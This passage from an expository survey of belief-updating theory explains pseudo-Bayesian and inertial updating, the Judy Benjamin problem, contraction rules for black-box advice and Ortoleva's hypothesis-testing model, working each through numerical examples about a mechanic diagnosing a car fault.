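After the statement about states 1 and 2, she again considers state 3 more likely than state 2, which contradicts what she learned in the previous step. Zhao calls this recency bias and proves that every pseudo-Bayesian rule except the radical one is susceptible to it. If a rule never lowers the probability of a possible event to zero on hearing a comparison between two possible events, the bias can also be persistent, so that her beliefs violate one of the statements however often she hears them. The radical agent avoids the bias, but in this example two mild comparisons make her certain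 of state 1, as her beliefs go from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8, 0) and then to (1, 0, 0).

As the table continues, the conservative agent's beliefs approach 1/3 for each state, which satisfies both statements. She would reach the same belief in one step by moving to the nearest belief that satisfies both statements, so in this example repetition makes up for her poor memory. Zhao proves a general result that he calls a qualitative law of large numbers. If the agent keeps hearing every statement in a finite list at regular intervals, her beliefs converge to a distribution that satisfies them all, provided that some such distribution gives no probability to anything she has ruled out. The proof works because no correction takes her further from any belief that satisfies the whole list, and every large correction takes her closer.

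Under this law of large numbers, the agent's beliefs converge to some distribution consistent with the statements, but not necessarily to the true frequencies, as under the ordinary law. If the true probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, both statements in the example would be true, but the agent would still end up assigning probability 1/3 to each state.

Under the neutral rule, the agent's beliefs do not always settle. In the same example they move to (0.200, 0.533, 0.267), then (0.489, 0.244, 0.267), then (0.489, 0.341, 0.170), where both statements hold and she stops updating. But suppose an event A has a prior below 1/2, and she hears alternately that A is at least as likely as its complement and that the complement is at least as likely as A. The probability of A then jumps between 2/3 and 1/3 forever, whereas the conservative agent settles on 1/2 after one statement.

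A Bayesian who hears the same evidence twice learns nothing the second time, because she has already taken it into account. The agents in a 2003 model by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel go to the other extreme and treat every repetition as new, independent evidence, so they become steadily more convinced. Zhao's agent ignores an immediate repetition of a statement and reacts to the statement again only if something else has undone its effect.

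We can test the model through its Exchangeability axiom. Fully verifying the axiom would require knowing how an agent responds to every statement from every prior, but one person's sequence of beliefs can refute it. For example, she violates the axiom if she shows recency bias after two orthogonal statements, such as the ones comparing {1} with {3, 4, 5} and {3} with {4, 5}.

### Does agreement teach nothing?

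Stationarity is the most doubtful of the axioms. Zhao argues that the agent has no beliefs about which statements she might hear, so a statement that fits her prior gives her no reason to change it. But people who ask for a second opinion usually feel surer when it agrees with the first. Suppose the mechanic thinks her colleague would say the battery is at least as likely as the starter to be at fault 80% of the time if the battery is flat, 30% if the starter has failed and 50% if the pump is broken. If he says this, Bayes' rule raises her probability for the battery from 0.60 to 0.79.

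Stationarity is also hard to combine with expecting to hear one comparison or the other. Suppose the mechanic knows that her colleague is about to tell her either that the battery is at least as likely as the starter or the reverse. If he agrees with her, she stays at 0.60 for the battery. If he disagrees, the conservative rule takes her to 0.475. Unless she is sure that he will agree, she expects her confidence to fall on average, though she has no reason to lower it now. A Bayesian can't be in this position, because her prior always equals the average of the posteriors she expects. So no likelihoods for the two statements could reproduce the mechanic's behaviour. The proof that Bayes' rule permits almost any response to an unknown source doesn't apply here, because it assumes that she might also have received a report of any plain event.

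Zhao's defence therefore fits Alice, who never expected to learn anything from her neighbour, better than it fits a patient on the way to a second doctor. Giving up the axiom would be a considerable loss, however, because the proof that ratios stay fixed relies on it. Exchangeability is enough by itself only for statements of an exact ratio.

Stationarity describes behaviour better than these arguments suggest. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI system's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. Because there are only two states, each verdict is a comparison of the kind Zhao studies. Participants left 78.6% of their answers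 unchanged. When they were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the system agreed, the average change was 0.008.

That last figure is weak evidence, since an answer above 90% has little room to rise. Answers near the middle of the scale are more informative. Stationarity predicts that "More likely Over 21" will not change the answer of anyone at 50% or above, but on average participants stopped reacting only from about 62%. After "More likely Under 21", they stopped reacting only at about 31% or below, instead of the predicted 50%. So people who leaned slightly toward the system's answer became more confident when it agreed with them, while those who leaned further did not. A Bayesian at 70% would have risen to about 87%, given how often the system was right for each age group and assuming that its errors were unrelated to hers. Half the participants were given these success rates,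 and they updated much as the others did.

Participants varied a good deal around these averages. When Kovach and colleagues tested each participant separately, only 46.7% showed a clear point beyond which agreement had no effect. Stationarity could still hold if people read "more likely" as a stronger claim, such as "at least 62% likely", and ignore it only when they already believe that much. Dropping the axiom can produce odd results. In the Contraction Rule of Ke, Wu and Zhao (2024), each message moves the agent's belief toward a fixed value, which the experimenters estimated at 0.85 for "More likely Over 21". Someone who was already 95% sure would fall to 92% on hearing that the system agreed with her.

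The same experiment raises a more serious problem for the conservative rule when the message contradicts a participant's initial belief. Participants who had given a probability of at most 0.1 and then saw "More likely Over 21" moved on average from 0.025 to 0.318. The rule would have moved them to 0.5, because Zhao's agent always accepts the comparison in full.

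## Updating on a set of candidate probability distributions

Zhao's rule handles only comparisons, but the mechanic may get other kinds of information about probabilities. A trade journal may report that the fuel pump is to blame in 10% to 20% of cars like this one, or two diagnostic programs may give her different odds with no indication of which to believe. The October 2026 version of *Inertial Updating with General Information* covers all such statements by treating each as the set of probability distributions it permits, called an information constraint. The set must include its own boundary, and it must either contain every mixture of its members or be a finite list. The agent adopts the permitted distribution nearest her prior, by her own measure of distance. If the mechanic's prior is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and she uses prior-first KL, she updates as follows.

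| Statement | What it permits | New belief: battery, starter, pump |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is good | battery = 0 | 0, 0.875, 0.125 |
| The battery is good with probability 0.8 | battery = 0.2 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| The pump is to blame in 10% to 20% of cases | pump between 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.568, 0.332, 0.10 |
| The starter is at least as likely as the battery | starter ≥ battery | 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 |
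| One of two programs is right | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) or (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 |

The earlier paper *Updating Probabilities* describes this procedure for relative entropy (KL divergence), under which a closed, convex set always has exactly one nearest belief. A finite list can produce a tie, so the agent also needs a fixed way of breaking ties. The new paper lets the measure of distance vary from agent to agent and examines what an agent's choices must look like if she updates this way.

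### Why Bayes' rule gives no guidance

If the mechanic treats a statement as a signal, she can reach almost any conclusion by choosing suitable likelihoods, and there is a recipe for finding them. A rule agrees with Bayes' rule for some table of likelihoods exactly when the prior is a weighted average of all the posteriors the agent might reach, with a positive weight on each. The weights are the probabilities she gives to hearing each message, and the likelihood of a message in state s is

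weight × posterior(s) / prior(s)

On hearing that the starter is more likely than the battery, she moved to (0.20, 0.40, 0.40). The likelihoods that produce this result come from giving that statement a weight of 0.1. For a broken pump, for example, the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.40/0.05 = 0.8. The other messages then have to account for the rest of her prior, (0.58, 0.31, 0.01), and they do if she thinks her colleague would otherwise have named the fault outright. She could justify nearly any other reaction in the same way by giving the statement a small enough weight.

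*Inertial Updating with General Information* proves this "anything goes" result for any finite collection of statements that includes a report of every event. As long as the agent reacts to those reports in the right direction, she can react to ranges, comparisons and forecasts in any way. The result isn't an argument against Bayes' rule for someone who knows how her source works.

The paper also shows that its framework can reproduce ordinary Bayesian updating on a known signal. For the clicking noise, prior-first KL gives the Bayesian posterior if the set consists of the beliefs for which

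1.17 × battery + 0.731 × starter + 5.85 × pump = 1

Each coefficient is the overall probability of a click, 0.585, divided by the likelihood of a click given that fault. The mechanic therefore needs the likelihoods before she can write down the constraint, and another f-divergence would need different coefficients. This makes the two approaches compatible, but it doesn't give her an easier way to get the Bayesian answer.

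### Axioms for moving to the nearest belief

As in the model for events, the data are the agent's rankings of acts before and after each piece of information. Compliance requires that if the information is a single distribution, she adopts it. For example, a patient whose doctor puts the chance of success at exactly 70% will bet on success at those odds. Internal Consistency requires every set to have a member that would have led her to the same ranking if she had heard it alone. With the usual expected-utility axioms, these two conditions guarantee that her new belief belongs to the set. They don't connect that belief to her prior, so they would allow a mechanic to always adopt the member that is worst for the pump.

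Most of the connection comes from Informational Betweenness, which requires that if a broad set and a narrower set inside it lead to the same preferences, every set in between does too. Suppose the mechanic moves the starter's probability to 0.5 both when she hears that it is at least 0.5 and when she hears that it is between 0.5 and 0.75. She must then also move it to 0.5 when she hears that it is between 0.5 and 0.9.

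The axiom works much like a standard condition on choosing from menus, under which removing dishes that a diner didn't choose can't change her choice. If the mechanic adopts forecast A from a list of three, she must still adopt A when the list shrinks to A and B. So she can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in pairs, because whichever she adopted from all three would lose to one of the others. Her choices therefore come from a single ranking of beliefs, and in the model a higher rank means a shorter distance from the prior. Three more technical axioms make the distance continuous. The theorem then holds in both directions, and the data determine the distance up to an order-preserving rescaling.

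Betweenness excludes some natural reactions. A person who always takes the middle of a range settles on a probability of 0.75 when told it is "between 0.5 and 1" or "between 0.7 and 0.8", but on 0.85 when told it is "between 0.7 and 1". No measure of distance can represent her updating, because she treats the endpoints as hints about where the truth lies. Inertial updating assumes that she uses a statement only to rule out probabilities.

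Compliance is also demanding, since few people adopt a stranger's forecast in full. Weighted inertial updating relaxes Compliance by moving the agent only part of the way from her prior to the nearest belief the information permits, as in the looser version of the model for events. If the mechanic puts a weight w of 0.2 on her prior and hears that the starter is at least as likely as the battery, she moves to (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and still thinks the battery more likely. She still keeps her prior if the information already permits it. The paper characterises this version by replacing Compliance with three weaker axioms, and presents w as a measure of how little she trusts the source. But w is the same for every statement, so an agent who trusts the trade journal more than she trusts her colleague needs a separate w for each source.

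### Bayesians who disagree

For statements of the form "E has probability β", *Inertial Updating with General Information* treats Jeffrey's rule as the natural extension of Bayes' rule and calls it Extended Bayesian Updating. The matching axiom is a version of dynamic consistency, which requires that if two acts yield the same outside E, the agent ranks them the same way before and after learning that E has probability β. The mechanic was indifferent between a bet of 7 units on the pump and one of 1 unit on the starter. When she learns that the battery is good with probability 0.8, each bet is worth 0.70 plus whatever both pay for a flat battery, so she is still indifferent.

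Every f-divergence leads to this rule. The paper proves a near converse for three or more states. If the distance is a sum of smooth, strictly convex terms, one for each state, and the axiom holds, the distance must be an f-divergence. For a single prior, the proof covers only beliefs that don't raise any state's probability too far, but this restriction isn't needed if the axiom holds for every prior. The paper therefore counts an agent as Bayesian in this wider setting if she minimises an f-divergence.

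All such agents also agree about ranges. They move the probability of the event to the nearest end of the range and keep the ratios inside and outside the event. They can disagree about comparisons, because a comparison may force the ratios themselves to change. The owner of the fair die who hears that 1 is at least as likely as {3, 4, 5} reaches Zhao's conservative answer under prior-first KL, while posterior-first KL gives her (0.317, 0.183, 0.106, 0.106, 0.106, 0.183). Euclidean projection gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2), and so does the chi-squared divergence, an f-divergence, because the prior is uniform.

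The difference comes from how each distance weighs rises against falls in probability. In the conservative answer, the probability of 1 has doubled and those of 3, 4 and 5 have each fallen by a third. The agent can take a little probability from 1 and the same total from {3, 4, 5} and give it to 2 and 6, and the comparison stays true. This makes the doubling less extreme but the fall worse. Under prior-first KL, the two effects on the distance cancel exactly, so she keeps the conservative answer. Under posterior-first KL and the chi-squared divergence, reducing the doubling matters more, so she moves some probability to 2 and 6, which the statement didn't mention.

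Prior-first KL is the only f-divergence for which learning a ratio statement, such as "A is at least twice as likely as B", never changes the probabilities of states outside A and B, whatever the ratio and the prior. If this condition covers just plain comparisons, such as "A is at least as likely as B", it singles out prior-first KL only among the α-divergences. Anyone who finds the condition compelling has a reason to use prior-first KL, but the condition isn't part of what makes an agent Bayesian here.

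People who share a prior can also come to disagree after receiving the same list of forecasts. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob share the prior (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and a scientific panel reports that the true distribution is either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Alice uses prior-first KL and adopts the second distribution. Bob uses a distance equivalent to the Hellinger distance and adopts the first. If each starts with 5 units of a good in every state, both now expect to gain from a bet that gives Alice 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in the others, and gives Bob the rest. Under the usual theorems, traders who share a prior and have already insured each other fully can't find such a bet after public news.

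The example is delicate because the two forecasts are almost equally far from the prior by either measure. Alice's distances are 0.0241 and 0.0238, and Bob's are 0.0059 and 0.0061. The paper gives a general test for when such a disagreement is possible, using the ratios of each forecast's probabilities to the prior ones. Every f-divergence ranks one forecast as nearer only if its ratios are averages of the other's, where the averaging comes from noise that leaves the prior unchanged. With a prior of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the forecast (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has ratios of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, while (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4. No average of the first three ratios can be as low as 0.4, and no average of the others can be as high as 1.6, so two Bayesians can pick different forecasts.

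### Judy Benjamin

Philosophers had met the same problem decades earlier. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) builds a test case from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost during war games in an area divided between the Blue Army, her own side, and the Red Army. Each side's territory has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Before the radio fails, an officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area.

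The message fixes the odds within Red territory at three to one. The question is whether it should change her probability of 1/2 for Blue territory. Let x be her new probability for Red. Under prior-first KL she must minimise, apart from constants,

−½ ln x − ½ ln(1 − x)

The minimum is at x = 1/2, so her probability for Blue doesn't change. Under posterior-first KL she must minimise

0.131x + x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))

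The distance between her new odds within Red and the old even odds is 0.131. This distance is weighted by her new probability for Red, so she can reduce the total by thinking Red less likely. Her probability for Blue rises to about 0.533. Van Fraassen joked that she seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking, more so as the news about Red territory got worse.

| Distance | Fair die: face 1 | Fair die: 2 and 6, each | Judy: Blue territory | Judy: Blue, as 3/4 approaches 1 |
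|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-first KL | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Hellinger | 0.326 | 0.174 | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| Posterior-first KL | 0.317 | 0.183 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Chi-squared or Euclidean | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.556 | 0.667 |

Most people think that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. Grove and Halpern (2013) report in *Probability Update* that van Fraassen found this overwhelmingly in informal surveys of seminar and conference audiences. They also argue against posterior-first KL, which raises the probability of Blue whatever odds the officer gives, unless they are even. If Judy knew that he was about to give uneven odds, she could predict that her confidence in Blue would rise, so she ought to raise it before hearing them.

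The main argument on the other side comes from Peter Williams, whom van Fraassen credits in a footnote. If the officer had put the probability at 1, Judy would have learned that she wasn't in the Red Second Company area, and Bayes' rule would have raised Blue to 2/3. An update that leaves Blue at 1/2 for every probability short of 1 must therefore jump to 2/3 when the probability reaches 1. Prior-first KL has this jump, which is the same kind that makes Leitgeb and Pettigrew's account of near-certain evidence implausible. With the other distances in the table, the probability of Blue rises smoothly to 2/3.

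Grove and Halpern treat the message as evidence about what headquarters believes. In their model, Judy has a uniform probability distribution over the distributions headquarters might hold over the four areas, and headquarters would always have reported its odds within Red, whatever they were. They then apply Bayes' rule in this larger space. The probability headquarters gives to Red is independent of how it divides that probability within Red, so Judy's probability for Blue stays at 1/2 however close the reported probability is to 1. In Williams's case, by contrast, Judy learns a fact about where she is, and that fact was twice as probable if she was in Blue territory as if she was in Red.

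The right answer depends on how the officer got his figure, which the message doesn't state. Suppose it comes from a search of the Red Second Company area that failed to find the patrol but would have found it two times in three if it was there. Bayes' rule then gives odds of three to one within Red, as he said, but raises the probability of Blue to 0.6. If the figure instead comes from a landmark that Judy described, three times as common in the Red Headquarters area as in any other, the odds within Red are again three to one, but the probability of Blue falls to 1/3. The officer's remark that he doesn't know whether she has strayed suggests that his information concerned only the layout of Red territory, in which case the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. Prior-first KL gives the right answer for this story because it fits that background, but that background can't always be assumed.

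Grove and Halpern conclude that no mechanical rule is likely to be satisfactory in general, though they admit that their own result rests on several strong assumptions. Some philosophers have instead looked for background assumptions that suit posterior-first KL. According to McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019), Anubav Vasudevan reads it as Judy charitably assuming that her informant has left out nothing relevant. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports the principle of maximum entropy, the family of methods that includes posterior-first KL. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn think the right distance varies with context, and recommend prior-first KL for some cases and the Hellinger distance for others.

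Eva and colleagues defend prior-first KL for every case on grounds of accuracy. They argue that context matters earlier, when the agent decides what constraints the message imposes. If Judy takes the officer's admission of ignorance to mean that Blue should stay at 1/2, and adds this as a constraint, every f-divergence gives her the same belief. They illustrate the point with Lena, a scientist who learns that a hypothesis makes some experimental result much more probable than she had thought. She should become more confident in the hypothesis if she already expects the result, and less confident if she expects the opposite. Prior-first KL alone would leave her confidence unchanged in both cases.

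They propose that Lena add the constraint that the hypothesis becomes more probable if she gives the result a probability above 1/2, and less probable if she gives it one below 1/2. This doesn't work as stated. Under prior-first KL, the nearest belief leaves the probability of the hypothesis unchanged, and a strict "more probable" excludes that belief. Whatever belief she then chooses, another is nearer to the prior, so there is no minimum. If the constraint allows equality, she doesn't move at all. The proposal gives the direction in which Lena should move but not how far. To determine that, she would have to say more about what she learns from the result, as in Judy's case.

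### Recommendations from a black box

Some sources give advice without probabilities, such as an app that recommends replacing the starter rather than the battery. In *Learning from a Black Box*, Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022) study an agent who receives such advice and knows only that the source recommends whatever is best according to its own belief. A recommendation therefore identifies the set of beliefs under which the recommended option is best. If the two repairs cost the same, the set for "replace the starter" contains the beliefs that make the starter at least as likely as the battery to be at fault.

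Ke and colleagues propose the contraction rule. Each recommendation I has a recommended belief r(I), which belongs to the permitted set, and a weight ε(I) of at least 0 and less than 1:

ρ = ε(I) × prior + (1 − ε(I)) × r(I)

With a weight of 0.5 and a recommended belief of (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), the mechanic moves from her prior to (0.45, 0.475, 0.075). She now thinks the starter is the most likely of the three possibilities, which could never happen under the conservative rule.

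The contraction rule and weighted inertial updating both mix the prior with a permitted belief. In weighted inertial updating, the permitted belief depends on the prior, and the weight doesn't depend on the message. The contraction rule lets the weight vary with the message, but the permitted belief is the same for everyone who shares the rule, whatever their prior. The contraction rule therefore can't reproduce Bayes' rule for events, under which the belief a person moves toward depends on their prior odds.

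The rule depends on the menu from which the source chose. "Replace the starter" may carry more weight when the app had four options than when it had two, even if both recommendations permit the same beliefs. The menu is part of the message, so the rule still doesn't depend on the decision problem in the sense used here. The mechanic would form the same belief from the recommendation if she had no car to repair. But when the menu is also the list of repairs she must choose from, an observer can't tell whether it affected her belief as part of the message or as her set of choices.

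Two axioms characterise the rule when there are at least three states and enough acts. Strong confidence monotonicity requires that, for every pair of acts, if one agent sees a smaller advantage than another agent does in choosing the first act over the second, she still does after both hear the same recommendation. This forces the difference between their beliefs to keep its direction and to shrink or grow by the same factor for every pair of priors. Some belief is then unaffected by the recommendation, and every other prior moves a fixed fraction of the way toward it. Weak long-run compliance requires that if independent sources of equal quality keep making the same recommendation, the agent accepts it in the limit. This puts the unaffected belief in the permitted set and keeps ε below 1.

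Bayes' rule can violate the second axiom. Suppose a car has one of two possible faults, and towing it to a specialist is worth 0.6 of a correct repair, so towing is best only when each fault has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A Bayesian who keeps hearing "tow it" multiplies her odds by the same factor each time. Unless the advice is uninformative, she ends up certain of one fault, and then she shouldn't tow the car. She could reply that many independent sources would reveal the fault. Ke and colleagues answer that an agent who doesn't understand her sources won't trust any model of them enough to remove all her doubt.

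Their impossibility result concerns a stronger axiom, strong long-run compliance. If independent sources alternate forever between two options that can both be best at once, this axiom requires the agent to end up indifferent between them. No rule satisfies both this axiom and strong confidence monotonicity. To see why, suppose the app in the mechanic's problem can recommend replacing the battery, the starter or the pump, or towing the car, which is now worth half as much as a correct repair whatever the fault. Towing is best when no fault has a probability above 0.5. Any rule that satisfies both axioms would have to be a contraction rule. If the app alternates between "tow it" and "replace the battery", the mechanic can settle at indifference only if the recommended belief for towing gives the battery exactly 0.5. The same argument for the other two repairs requires that belief to give 0.5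 to the starter and 0.5 to the pump, so the three probabilities would sum to 1.5, which is impossible.

In the published version of *Learning from a black box*, Ke, Wu and Zhao (2024) present the conflict as one between the contraction rule and "compliance with balanced recommendations". Distance-minimising rules such as Zhao's tend to keep that property and give up strong confidence monotonicity. In the 2022 version, they defend the opposite choice, keeping strong confidence monotonicity and giving up compliance with balanced recommendations. Their example is apps that alternate between recommending two restaurants, from which a person needn't conclude that the restaurants are equally good.

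The defence is reasonable, but it is harder to accept that beliefs under the contraction rule may never settle. With two states, a weight of 0.5 and recommended beliefs at the two extremes, an agent who hears alternating advice ends up moving between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, depending on what she heard last. Two people can also disagree permanently, even though both respond to every piece of advice. Suppose they share a prior and hear the same alternating advice. One gives her previous belief a weight of 0.3 after advice for the first option and 0.7 after advice for the second, while the other does the reverse. The first person's probability that the first option is right then ends up alternating between 0.62 and 0.89, and the second person's between 0.11 and 0.38.

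## Changing the prior after surprising news

Under the rules described so far, the agent still starts from her prior, however unlikely the news was under it. She could instead decide that the prior was wrong. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an investor who chooses a portfolio using beliefs that come from an economic model. In normal times she updates them by Bayes' rule. Then a financial crisis occurs, which was possible but very unlikely under her model. She may conclude that she was using the wrong model and pick a new one in light of the crisis.

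Ortoleva cites a good deal of evidence of this kind of overreaction to improbable news. He wanted a rule that allows it, leaves ordinary updating as it is, and still works after null events. The published article, Ortoleva (2012), also applies the rule to equilibrium in games.

### The hypothesis testing model

The agent has a finite list of candidate priors and a second-order prior ρ, which gives each of them a weight. She uses only the candidate with the largest weight as her working prior μ₀, rather than averaging the candidates. She also has a surprise threshold ε, with 0 ≤ ε < 1. When she learns the event E, she proceeds as follows.

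1. If μ₀(E) is above ε, she applies Bayes' rule to the working prior.
2. If μ₀(E) is at or below ε, she multiplies the weight of each candidate π by the probability it gave to the news, which yields ρ(π) × π(E).
3. She adopts the candidate with the largest product and applies Bayes' rule to that one.

The second step applies Bayes' rule to the second-order prior, without the rescaling. The model's name comes from statistics, since the agent treats her prior as a hypothesis and tests it against the news. The rule doesn't use her options or payoffs, so it is independent of the decision problem as long as ρ and ε are.

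Suppose the mechanic's list of faults is the battery, the starter, the pump and a blown fuse. Her working theory is that this is an old car on a cold morning, in which case the faults have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35, 0.04 and 0.01. Her other theory is that someone has fitted a stereo that overloads the wiring, in which case the probabilities are 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40. The second-order weights on the two theories are 0.8 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.10.

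She now learns that the battery and the starter both work, so the fault is in the pump or the fuse. This had a probability of 0.05 under her working prior, which is below the threshold. The product for the old-car theory is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and for the stereo theory it is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. She switches to the stereo theory, and Bayes' rule then gives 0.2 for the pump and 0.8 for the fuse. If she had kept her working prior, it would have given 0.8 for the pump and 0.2 for the fuse.

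A Bayesian with the same two theories would use both. After the news their weights are 0.04/0.14 = 0.29 and 0.10/0.14 = 0.71, and averaging the two conclusions gives 0.37 for the pump and 0.63 for the fuse. The mechanic instead drops the theory that should still have 29% of the weight. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes a simpler kind of agent, called "best-fit", who ignores the weights and always uses whichever model gave the news the highest probability. Such agents can switch models after quite ordinary news.

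| Rule | After "the battery works": starter, pump, fuse | After "the battery and the starter work": pump, fuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule on the working prior | 0.875, 0.10, 0.025 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Hypothesis testing | 0.875, 0.10, 0.025 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| Bayes' rule on both theories | 0.71, 0.11, 0.18 | 0.37, 0.63 |
| Best fit | 0.375, 0.125, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80 |

A surprise makes the mechanic reconsider her theory, but she may keep it. With two candidates, she switches only if the news was more probable under the rival by a factor greater than the ratio of the weights, which is 4 here. The factor is 10 for "pump or fuse" and 2 for "the battery works", so she switches only after the first, and any threshold from 0.05 up to 1 leads to the same beliefs. Because several thresholds can fit the same behaviour, Ortoleva always reports the smallest, which is 0.05 for the mechanic.

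The threshold matters more when the rival is nearly as credible as the working theory. If the working theory had a weight of 0.6 and the stereo theory 0.4, the stereo theory would have the larger product after the news that the battery works, 0.32 against 0.24. But the working prior gave this news a probability of 0.40, which is above a threshold of 0.10, so a mechanic with that threshold would keep the working theory without comparing the products.

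The threshold also means that a tiny change in her working prior can greatly change her beliefs after the news. Suppose the working prior had given "pump or fuse" a probability of 0.101 instead of 0.099, with the same odds of four to one in favour of the pump. She would then put 0.8 on the pump instead of 0.2. Probably no one's threshold is that sharp, but a blurred one could produce much the same behaviour on average.

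### News that arrives in pieces

Ortoleva's formal model has a single round of news. It describes how the agent ranks acts beforehand and after each event she might learn. If the mechanic learns two things, the model treats them as one event, so their order can't matter. We can extend the model by letting her apply the threshold again to her current beliefs each time she learns something, but then the order does matter.

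Suppose she first learns only that the battery works. She gave this a probability of 0.40, which is above the threshold, so she applies Bayes' rule and moves to 0.875 for the starter, 0.10 for the pump and 0.025 for the fuse. Then she learns that the starter works too. She now gives this a probability of 0.125, which is also above the threshold, so she applies Bayes' rule again and ends with 0.8 for the pump. She never notices that her theory has done badly, because neither piece of news was surprising enough.

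If she tests the starter first and finds that it works, the probability that the battery is at fault rises to 0.92. The news that the battery works then has a probability of only 0.077, so she goes back to her second-order prior, updates it on everything she has learned, and switches to a different prior.

| How she learns that both work | Probability of each piece of news | Pump | Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
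| Both at once | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Battery, then starter | 0.40, then 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Starter, then battery | 0.65, then 0.077 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

She could avoid this by always testing her original prior against everything she has learned. But any particular long record of data is improbable, even under a true theory. Each sequence of four flips of a fair coin has a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625, so an agent with a threshold of 0.10 would reconsider whether the coin was fair after any four flips. She might well decide that it was, but the threshold would no longer separate surprising news from routine news.

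Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2012) makes the same point about Ortoleva's model. Even if the threshold is small, it may be certain that some event with a probability below it will occur. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem and deal with it by controlling the overall chance of rejecting a true model. The mechanic would have to decide in advance which combinations of results count against her theory, and make sure that their total probability was small. Weinstein shows that an agent who does this can lose only a little to anyone exploiting her inconsistency.

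### Dynamic coherence

Ortoleva keeps the expected-utility axioms and consequentialism, and replaces dynamic consistency with dynamic coherence, which rules out circular reactions to news. Suppose an agent would be sure of A₂ if she learned A₁, sure of A₃ if she learned A₂, and sure of A₁ if she learned A₃. Dynamic coherence requires her to have the same beliefs whichever of the three she learns. The same requirement applies to cycles of any length.

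A cycle does not violate the axiom if beliefs are the same after every event in it, as with a mechanic who would be certain of a flat battery after learning "battery or starter", "battery or pump" or "battery or fuse". Bayes' rule also satisfies the axiom whenever the events have positive probability. If someone using it is sure of A₂ after learning A₁, the states in A₁ but outside A₂ had zero prior probability, so A₂ was at least as probable as A₁. The events in a full cycle must therefore be equally probable and differ only in states with zero probability, so Bayes' rule gives the same posterior after each.

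Dynamic coherence doesn't imply dynamic consistency. The mechanic with two theories is dynamically coherent, as every hypothesis-testing agent is, but she doesn't keep to her plans. Before she knew whether the battery and starter worked, she would have chosen a bet on the pump over an equal bet on the fuse, with either bet settled only if both parts worked. After learning that they do, she prefers the bet on the fuse.

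Dynamic consistency doesn't imply dynamic coherence, because it doesn't constrain beliefs after null events. Suppose a mechanic is certain that the fault is a flat battery. If she learned that the fault was in the starter or the pump, she would become certain it was the starter. Given "pump or fuse" she would become certain it was the pump, and given "starter or fuse", the fuse. All three events had a prior of zero, so she can't violate dynamic consistency after any of them, but her reactions are circular, which violates dynamic coherence.

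Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies his axioms exactly when some hypothesis testing model describes her. Many agents satisfy them. Weinstein points out that dynamic coherence requires nothing of someone who always gives positive probability to every state consistent with the news. If she is sure of A₂ after learning A₁, then A₁ must lie inside A₂, so the events in a cycle are all the same event. We can choose the second-order prior to fit whatever beliefs such an agent reports. Inertial updating describes the same choices as the hypothesis testing model, and there we could choose a distance to fit her beliefs.

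The largest product in step 3 must be unique. Otherwise, we could give equal weight to every possible prior and set the threshold near 1, and every prior that gives the news probability 1 would tie for the largest product. The model would then fit every expected-utility maximiser, including those whose reactions to news form a cycle.

Even with this condition, an observer can learn little about the rival theories from the mechanic's choices. After "pump or fuse", the observer sees only that she puts 0.2 on the pump and 0.8 on the fuse. She would behave in the same way if the stereo theory gave the battery and the starter 0.50 and 0 instead of 0.20 and 0.30. Ortoleva notes that we can also add theories with weights so low that she never uses them. We can therefore get sharp predictions from the model only if we know the candidate priors and their weights from some other source, such as the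 economic models that an investor's firm runs.

### A threshold of zero

If the threshold is zero, only null events can surprise the agent, so she follows Bayes' rule wherever it gives an answer and looks for a new prior only when it doesn't. Ortoleva proves that this is the case in which she satisfies dynamic consistency as well as dynamic coherence. With a threshold of zero, the mechanic would keep her old-car theory after learning "pump or fuse" and put 0.8 on the pump. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) has a similar special case for an agent learning about causes. She is certain which variables influence which, learns only how strong the influences are, and re-evaluates her world view only when no strengths could explain the data.

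*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) shows that this version of the model is still more permissive than Myerson's conditional probability systems. In a version of the paper's coin example, the agent expects heads or tails and has two backup theories. In the first, the coin lands on an edge, again with probability 7/8 for the thicker edge and 1/8 for the thinner one. In the second, it lands on one of two marked spots, each with probability 1/2. The weights of the three theories are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

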